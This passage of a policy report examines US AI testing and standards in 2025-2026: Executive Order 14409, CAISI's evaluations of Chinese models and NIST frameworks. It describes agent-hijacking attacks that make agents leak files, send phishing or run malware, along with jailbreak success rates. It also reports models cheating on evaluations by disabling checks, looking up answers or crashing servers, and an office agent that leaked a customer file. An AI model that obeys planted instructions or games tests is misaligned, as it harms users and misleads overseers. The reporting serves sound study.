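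The plan's recommendations on testing are narrower than Biden's. It lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities as the risks to evaluate in frontier models. The list does not include "system autonomy", privacy or discrimination. The plan also recommends removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from NIST's risk framework, and recommends that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

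Two further recommendations apply to foreign AI systems. The first was for CAISI to study Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to publish the results as appropriate. "Alignment" here means agreement with a foreign party's politics, so an American model could easily pass such a test and still deceive its users. The second was for agencies to look for backdoors and other malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy.

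### How Executive Order 14409 works

The administration returned to testing before release after AI models became much better at hacking. An analysis on Mondaq traces the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its process for new models has five steps:

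1. Agencies build a classified set of benchmarks to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
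5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who receive the model early.

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. A utility company could use the model to find holes in its own software before criminals have the same tool. Also to help defenders, the order has a Treasury-led clearinghouse coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

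Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk protect the developer's model while the government has access to it. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to press reports cited by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models and does not limit the government's other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter that led the company to suspend two models for all customers.

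The order doesn't specify what officials should look for during the 30 days or what they should do if they find a problem. They could study whether a model deceives its users, but they have no instruction to do so. Coverage depends entirely on a model's hacking ability, regardless of whether it follows its users' wishes. The leak of the customer file would matter here only if the model behind the office agent were also a skilled hacker.

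The benchmarks don't measure safeguards either. A high score shows that a model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, but not how often it would refuse to help the criminal. Choosing trusted partners controls who gets the model at first, but once the developer releases it more widely, the order leaves refusal training and filters up to the developer.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework through which companies would take part. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they finished it around August 1, 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies' systems. The White House went over the text with leading AI companies that week but did not publish it. According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners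 were.

People briefed at the White House told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", and it excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with concern about hacking, because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. "National-security risks" is also broader than "cyber capabilities", so the framework may cover more than hacking. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers loss of control.

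The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, not the framework. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1. On the group's behalf, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products, without legislation authorizing it to do so. The order's terms are voluntary, so on their face they don't support that claim, but a company that depends on government goodwill may not feel free to decline.

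On October 30, the government refused to release any of 30 records about the AI framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of these records that officials gave Protect Democracy. The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Officials argued that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", and also cited confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations.

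Another 28 of the records are messages to AI companies about which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, more than a month before officials finished the framework. This makes the secrecy more consequential, because the government was already influencing who could use a powerful model before it had settled the terms of the process.

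The framework was still unpublished in early November, but the White House has since gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the White House's "SI Force" had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. Safety auditors could examine far more than hacking if their instructions allow it.

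### Arguments for and against a narrow, secret test

There are good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. A published benchmark would show attackers which techniques worry the government, and developers could train their models on the answers. Some tests also depend on secret information about real threats, which is why Biden's memorandum provided for classified testing, especially on nuclear weapons.

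A narrow test has advantages too. Testers can check whether a model broke into a computer, but an alignment test may mislead them if the model behaves differently when observed. A narrow test also suits the NSA's experienced hackers and is easier to finish in 30 days. The White House gave a political reason when it announced the order. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", it wrote in a post quoted by PBS, arguing that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction", though he worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order may help the government find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse earlier.

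These arguments justify secret test questions better than they justify secret rules. Officials could publish how the process works, how they choose partners and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the benchmarks and exact threshold classified. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

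The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centers don't depend on AI companies for money, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be only partly independent. The proposal would also keep the order's original goals, so it might make the measurement of hacking ability more trustworthy but would not add a test of alignment.

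The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers could decline to join the voluntary review, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to reveal the risks. Collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would also give hackers a new target.

### Security arguments that include loss of control

A security framing can extend beyond hacking to control and alignment. Three days after EO 14409, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum requiring AI adopted by national-security agencies to be "steerable" and "controllable". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same day as EO 14409, listed "autonomy, alignment, and other threats to national security" among the concerns raised by more capable systems. The paper isn't binding, but its wording shows how easily alignment can be presented as a security problem.

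*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, argues that the government should treat AI as it already treats nuclear material, dangerous pathogens and weapons. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

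Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and systems and would review safeguards during development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would undergo documented risk assessments and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties.

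Nuclear practice is a better guide to some of these hazards than to others. Officials can classify a nuclear facility largely by how much dangerous material it holds and what a release would do. There is no comparable quantity for a model's tendency to resist correction, and the proposal doesn't explain how to measure that tendency. In describing the examiners' work, the proposal also emphasizes protecting models from "theft and misuse", which are threats from people. The hazard scale includes loss of control, but the examiners have no specific test for it.

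### Which properties each text covers

In the table below, "asked for" means that a text contains an instruction, recommendation or voluntary arrangement for someone to secure, assess or report on a property. This is a lower bar than "required" in the table of public-safety texts. "Research" means that the text asks only for research. Dangerous abilities have their own row because they are a reason to want safety properties rather than a safety property.

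| Property | NSM-25 | EO 14179 | AI Action Plan | EO 14409 | November 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Asked for (cyber only) | Asked for |
| Safeguards against misuse | Asked for | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Asked for |
| Robustness against attackers | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Absent | Absent |
| Weight security | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for |
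| Provenance and freedom from foreign influence | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Absent | Absent |
| Assured access for the state | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for |
| Reliability | Asked for | Absent | Asked for | Absent | Asked for (military AI) |
| Alignment | Research | Absent | Research | Absent | Mentioned |
| Human control | Asked for | Absent | Research | Absent | Asked for |
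| Fairness, privacy and other rights | Asked for | Political neutrality only | Political neutrality only | Absent | Absent |

The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from safety to security, and its example of security is protecting AI from cyberattacks. EO 14409, however, is mostly about protecting government networks, hospitals and banks from people who attack them with AI. None of its provisions address whether an AI system can itself withstand hostile inputs, such as the hidden instructions used in agent hijacking.

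Of the four presidential texts, NSM-25 and the Action Plan address both alignment and robustness, while EO 14179 and EO 14409 address neither, so the texts don't show robustness simply replacing alignment. The two that address both give more practical instructions on robustness, because agencies are to issue guidance on known attacks while alignment remains a subject for research.

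## What does the US testing center measure?

A testing office may do more or less than presidential orders require. The US office is a small one inside NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If a security framing moves attention from alignment to robustness, the tests from after the first renaming should focus less on alignment and more on robustness than the earlier ones.

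### What the AI Safety Institute tested

On November 20, 2024, the institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, hacking, critical infrastructure, conventional weapons "and more". The first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to build new tests together and to attack models in joint exercises.

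NIST wrote that the work would help maintain American leadership and "prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation". The national-security framing had therefore reached the institute's testing more than six months before "safety" was removed from its name. The named subjects do not include loss of control, although Biden's memorandum of the previous month, which the taskforce was supposed to put into practice, had included "system autonomy" among the subjects for the institute's tests. The words "and more" leave room for loss of control. The taskforce continued after the change of government, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part.

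The institute was also testing robustness against attackers. On January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office, it published the experiments in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The experiments used AgentDojo, a framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, chat and banking tools. Testers gave an agent a legitimate task and hid an instruction for a malicious task in the data it would read. They counted the agent as hijacked if it carried out the malicious task.

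These agents have this weakness because a language model usually receives its developer's instructions and outside data in one combined input, so an attacker can write an email that looks like data but contains instructions. The institute added its own malicious tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending a tailored phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet, and sending all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. The last task is similar to the case of the office agent that leaked its customer file, except that here an attacker causes the leak by hijacking the agent.

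The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted hijacking best. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the American and British institutes then used some of the office tasks to design new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model was the same throughout, so a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who studies it.

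Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate, from 57% when the testers tried each of five attacks once to 80% when they tried each 25 times. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have been enough. The average probably reached only 80% because the attacks differed so much in effectiveness. For example, it would be 80% if four attacks eventually succeeded and one never did.

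An average also gives sending a stranger a harmless email the same weight as stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The institute recommended looking at each malicious task separately, since an attack that rarely succeeds can still do great damage.

### The mandate of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then listed tasks for the center, most often citing national security as the reason for testing.

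Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had listed the same three subjects in the same order, along with autonomy. Lutnick's list doesn't mention autonomy, privacy, discrimination or freedom of expression.

The word "demonstrable" may matter as much as the omission. Testers can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack by getting it to help with one, but a tendency to escape control is much harder to demonstrate before it has done harm. Still, "such as" introduces examples, and the statement doesn't forbid CAISI to study autonomy.

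Most of the additions concern foreign systems. CAISI was to compare the abilities of American and adversaries' AI, track the adoption of foreign models, assess international competition, and look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Lutnick also wanted it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. These tasks fit a competitiveness framing at least as well as a security one.

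Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argue in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed. They concede that security work is well documented and measurable, but call it "potentially narrow". The omissions from Lutnick's list support them. However, TRAINS and the hijacking experiments are evidence against a sharp contrast between the old institute and the renamed one, because the institute that the paper describes as a home for long-term safety had already organized a good part of its testing around weapons and hackers.

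### DeepSeek and the number twelve

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as the AI Action Plan had directed. It compared three of them (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

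- In software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely, on average, to follow hijackers' instructions than the American frontier models in the test.
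- That DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American figure was 8%.
- DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January.

In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' passwords. That is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to connect such a model to real email. The figure of 12 is hard to interpret, though, because it is a ratio given without the underlying rates. Rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as rates of 84% and 7%, but a business would treat the two cases very differently. The jailbreak result is easier to use because it includes both rates, which also happen to differ by a factor of about 12.

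The ratio between two models' attack success rates also depends on which attacks are used. In the January experiments, better attacks had raised the success rate against a single model more than sevenfold. Other attacks might have produced a much smaller gap between DeepSeek and its American rivals, or a larger one. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported separate figures with a similar jailbreak gap: public jailbreaks got detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses from DeepSeek in 95% to 100% of tests, and from American models in 5% to 12%.

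An agent that sends passwords to a hacker has obeyed the wrong person without revealing any goal of its own or any loyalty to China. The software developer Hartford made part of this point in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objecting that CAISI had found no malicious behavior, only models that were easier to jailbreak because their maker had spent less on safety training.

Hartford also complained that CAISI had not tested older American models. The criticism is fair, because that comparison would help show whether Chinese models have a distinct weakness or are just behind American ones. Only eight months earlier, tailored attacks had succeeded against a leading American model 81% of the time. If robustness improves as developers work on it, Chinese models might catch up, and one of them had partly done so by the summer of 2026.

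### Political alignment and the eight-month lag

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model agrees with when testers ask it questions from a set list. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored very low in Spanish and Arabic.

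This measures one kind of foreign influence that a buyer might reasonably want to know about. An American company that tested the model only in English would have missed most of it. The score doesn't show the cause, however. A developer may have trained the model to repeat the party's views, or the model may have absorbed them from Chinese text, as Hartford suggested for DeepSeek. Like the Action Plan, the evaluation uses "alignment" in a political sense, and a model that repeated every party talking point could still follow its user's instructions.

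The rest of the Kimi evaluation dealt with ability and adoption. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, Kimi solved 50.5% of tasks, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5. A month after its release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point. The main findings include no results on hijacking or jailbreaks.

In May 2026, CAISI turned to the question of how far behind China was. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the lag at about eight months. The estimate rests on a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a level of ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

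p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of five subject areas equal weight. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 200 extra points of ability roughly triple its odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were more than ten times higher. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model was only about two months behind.

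CAISI's evaluation compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models only on ability and cost, and did not measure any safety property. Some results favored the Chinese model, which cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks that allowed a comparison. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to accuse the center of choosing tests that Chinese models would fail.

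### A Chinese model that resisted the known attacks

CAISI returned to security in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with downloadable weights in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable such model at the time. But it was well behind the best American models at hacking. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

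To test hijacking, CAISI used HijackEval, a private successor to its earlier experiments. An agent works in a simulated office, and testers plant malicious instructions in its email, calendar or documents. Four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions made twelve combinations. For each combination and model, CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice material, then used the best one on fresh material. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

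CAISI then used software that repeatedly invents and tests new attacks tailored to a model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models tested, but fewer than the closed American ones. The evidence is limited because this second test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place for the attack, and CAISI called the model just "probably more robust" than other open ones. Still, the result undermines the idea that weakness against hijacking is a fixed trait of Chinese models.

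The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even when testers added a publicly available jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that lacked an openly malicious purpose, so someone who didn't mention their plans would have got its help. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

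These comparisons partly reflect how the models are distributed. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with their developers' filters switched on for the security and safeguards tests. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, and acknowledged that Z.ai's service might give different results. That is the right test for a company planning to host the model itself, but it is less useful to a customer of Z.ai. CAISI also noted that anyone who hosts an open model can remove its refusals, however well it resists jailbreaks.

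### Deception, sabotage and cheating

The main findings of these four evaluations cover the following subjects.

| Subject | DeepSeek (September 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of use | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Resistance to hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
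| Safeguards against misuse | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Political content | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoors | No | No | No | No |
| Deception or sabotage by the model itself | No | No | No | No |

The GLM-5.2 assessment mentions "sabotage", but as something a malicious user might ask for help with. The empty row on backdoors is surprising because Lutnick had specifically told CAISI to look for them. Ordinary tests rarely reveal backdoors, so their absence from the findings is weak evidence that there were none.

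CAISI has nevertheless found behavior that looks like misalignment while checking its own tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the center searched its old test logs for models that had succeeded by cheating. Some models looked up answers on the internet or found newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. Others switched off the checks that would have shown their program was faulty. On one internal hacking benchmark, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

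Successful cheating showed up in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs on the public benchmarks and in 4.8% on the internal one. These are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases. None of the cases found involved an attacker. In each, a model had a legitimate task and took a shortcut that its testers didn't want, much as the office agent did when it sent a contractor the whole customer file.

CAISI treated cheating as a measurement problem. If a model can get a high score by cheating, the score doesn't show how good it is at hacking or programming, and honest models look worse by comparison. In NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*, the center said it did not try to judge whether a model understood that it was breaking the unwritten rules. It called models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions a "separate and important issue" but did not discuss it further.

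This division of labor is sensible for a measurement office, and a log is poor evidence of what a model understood. But the same material could support a test of alignment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly, so any success meant cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. CAISI could run such a test on each new model and vary how clearly the instructions forbid shortcuts.

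The center has people who could do this. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, as Transformer noted in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The gap in the center's published work is therefore more likely to come from its mandate, its small budget or limits on what it can publish than from a lack of expertise. NIST's (2026) overview of CAISI's testing, prepared in March, lists general ability, dual-use cyber, chemical and biological abilities, "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models, and agents' resistance to new attacks. Unpublished tests of American models may go further.

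### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

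Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter that his office published on June 30 as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's new role and asked that CAISI work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and testing organizations, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He based his argument for openness on American competitiveness and foreign threats, and didn't mention misalignment or loss of control.

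Some assessments still came out despite the pause. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July 8 but quotes a stock-market value from July 17, so CAISI probably released it after that. It included American models only for comparison. On July 23, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute of another Moonshot model.

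The public learned more about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most Americans use. The new federal framework, which reportedly covers only closed models, suggests one reason. A public score for a closed American model might help outsiders work out the classified threshold for hacking ability, while a score for an open Chinese model would reveal less about how the government handles models under the framework. Officials have not given this explanation, and a simpler one is that reports on Chinese weaknesses are politically welcome.

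In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. In the story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

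Two publications from that autumn concern misuse. One is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The company Scale AI built it with the center and released it on October 28. FedScoop reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models on it. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous.

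That result reflects the models' judgment as well as their safeguards, since they didn't act on a danger they had identified. In every question, though, the threat still comes from the person asking. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security areas to start with. The partnership dates from February 2025, before CAISI had that name.

On November 24, the center asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) sets a February 22 deadline for comments. Uplift measures what people can do with a model, so better guidance would improve testing for misuse but would not address the model's own goals.

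### How officials use the results

Politicians have used CAISI's findings mostly to argue against Chinese AI. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Lutnick said it showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A comment in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) welcomed it as confirmation of "what people have long warned" about Chinese models. The results support caution about letting the 2025 DeepSeek models manage an inbox, but a general claim about foreign AI would need tests of models from other countries and a comparison with American models that are equally open.

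Decisions about American models have depended less on the center's work. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced its withdrawal in June 2026, according to Transformer, but the results had little apparent influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over. No law requires AI companies or other agencies to act on CAISI's findings. Anthropic's published documentation for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

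Part of the difference comes from funding. The Associated Press reported that Congress gives the American center $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. A federal loan brings this year's total to about $15 million. The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and his successor resigned within months.

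Some members of Congress want to establish the center by statute. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated June 16, would keep it within NIST but rename it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", replacing "standards" with "security". Transformer reported that the bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business may conflict with testing for safety. A move to Defense would put the center under the same department as the NSA, which already helps set the threshold for covered models.

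## What do the standards bodies put first?

CAISI's evaluations describe particular models and go out of date when developers release new ones. Standards last longer because companies build them into contracts, audits and software. They also take years to write, so a standards body has to choose its subjects. Its first drafts reflect both what it considers urgent and what it already knows how to specify, and either could explain a decision to put security before alignment.

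### NIST's 2023 framework and its revision

Congress asked for a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in a law of 2020, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) was the result. It gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- It does its job accurately and consistently.
- It does not endanger people.
- It withstands attacks and recovers from failures.
- Someone answers for it, and information about it is available.
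- People can understand how it works and what its results mean.
- It protects personal privacy.
- It treats people fairly, and its makers keep harmful biases in check.

Security is one of seven items on the framework's list, which does not include alignment. The framework's summary does mention alignment with "intended aim and values", but this refers to people's decisions about how to design and use AI. A company could still use the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) to treat a misaligned system as unreliable or unsafe, but it would have to devise its own test for misalignment.

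In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI. A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of system or user. This one lists twelve risks, including help with weapons and harmful bias, but not misalignment. Biden was still president and the testing office still had "safety" in its name, so the changes of 2025 cannot explain the omission.

The Action Plan called for a revision that would delete the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and NIST describes the revision as in progress. The deletions could weaken the framework's treatment of fairness, but they would not change its treatment of security or reliability. The framework has no entry on alignment.

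NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page announces an April 7, 2026, concept note for the framework's newest offshoot, a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to guide operators toward specific risk-management practices. It could serve both safety and security, since either a faulty system or a hacker can cut off the power.

### Guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is the AI Safety Institute's guidance on misuse for developers of the most powerful models. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. NIST framed the subject as "risks to public safety and national security". After more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, the institute added guidance on hacking and on chemical and biological misuse, and an appendix on ways to evaluate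 models.

This guidance addresses people who use a capable model to build a weapon or break into computers, or who steal the model to do so. It therefore covers safeguards against misuse and the security of model weights. It does not cover a model that causes the same harm unprompted.

A security framing evidently doesn't guarantee that security guidance gets finished. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on the risks of hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but a NIST web page still listed the center's guidance, AI 800-1, as a draft in October 2026, 21 months after the second version.

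### Security controls, a profile and a taxonomy

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* draws on SP 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls such as limits on who can log in and records of what users do. An overlay selects controls from the catalog and adapts them to one type of system. NIST plans overlays for five cases: assistants based on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems.

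"Super intelligence" here is just a new name for "artificial intelligence". On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the federal government to switch to the new term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. NIST renamed the project three weeks later but did not change its earlier documents. The project's "super intelligence" includes ordinary programs that make predictions from past data.

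The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. These are the traditional aims of computer security, and they mean that only the right people see the data, nobody alters it improperly, and it is available when needed. NIST names model weights and training data among the components to protect. Organizations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, according to an earlier NIST page.

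That page also said that a first public draft was due early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which was still the newest document on the project's page that October. NIST started with predictive AI, the most familiar of the systems that the overlays cover, although its own experiments had shown how easily attackers can hijack agents. That order suggests that NIST considers ease of drafting as well as urgency.

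NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is at a similar stage, with a preliminary draft from December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025) explained that the draft uses the structure of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, whose functions are to govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A security team that already organizes its work this way can add AI to the same plan. The profile covers attacks on AI systems and the use of AI for defense, and the threat it addresses throughout is a hacker.

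On November 9, 2026, NIST released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), with comments due by December 18. One co-author works at Britain's AI Security Institute. The taxonomy sorts attacks by type of machine learning, by the stage of a system's life when they happen, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) said in a bulletin that the draft focuses on attacks on agents.

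The taxonomy sets no requirements, but it could have a lasting effect because NIST intends it to give other standards a common language. It classifies failures by what an attacker wants, so it has no place for a failure without an attacker. If later standards take their vocabulary from it, they will have precise terms for agent hijacking and data poisoning, but their writers will have to find their own term for an agent that takes a harmful shortcut.

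### Standards for agents

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* launched a broader program on February 17, 2026. The program has three parts: industry-led standards, with American leadership in international bodies; open-source protocols that let agents work together; and research on agent security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know which agent is making a request and on whose authority.

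The initiative aims to fix slow adoption. Companies won't buy agents they don't trust or can't connect to their other software. The announcement also refers to "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Its reasons are closer to a competitiveness framing than a security one, and it does not mention alignment.

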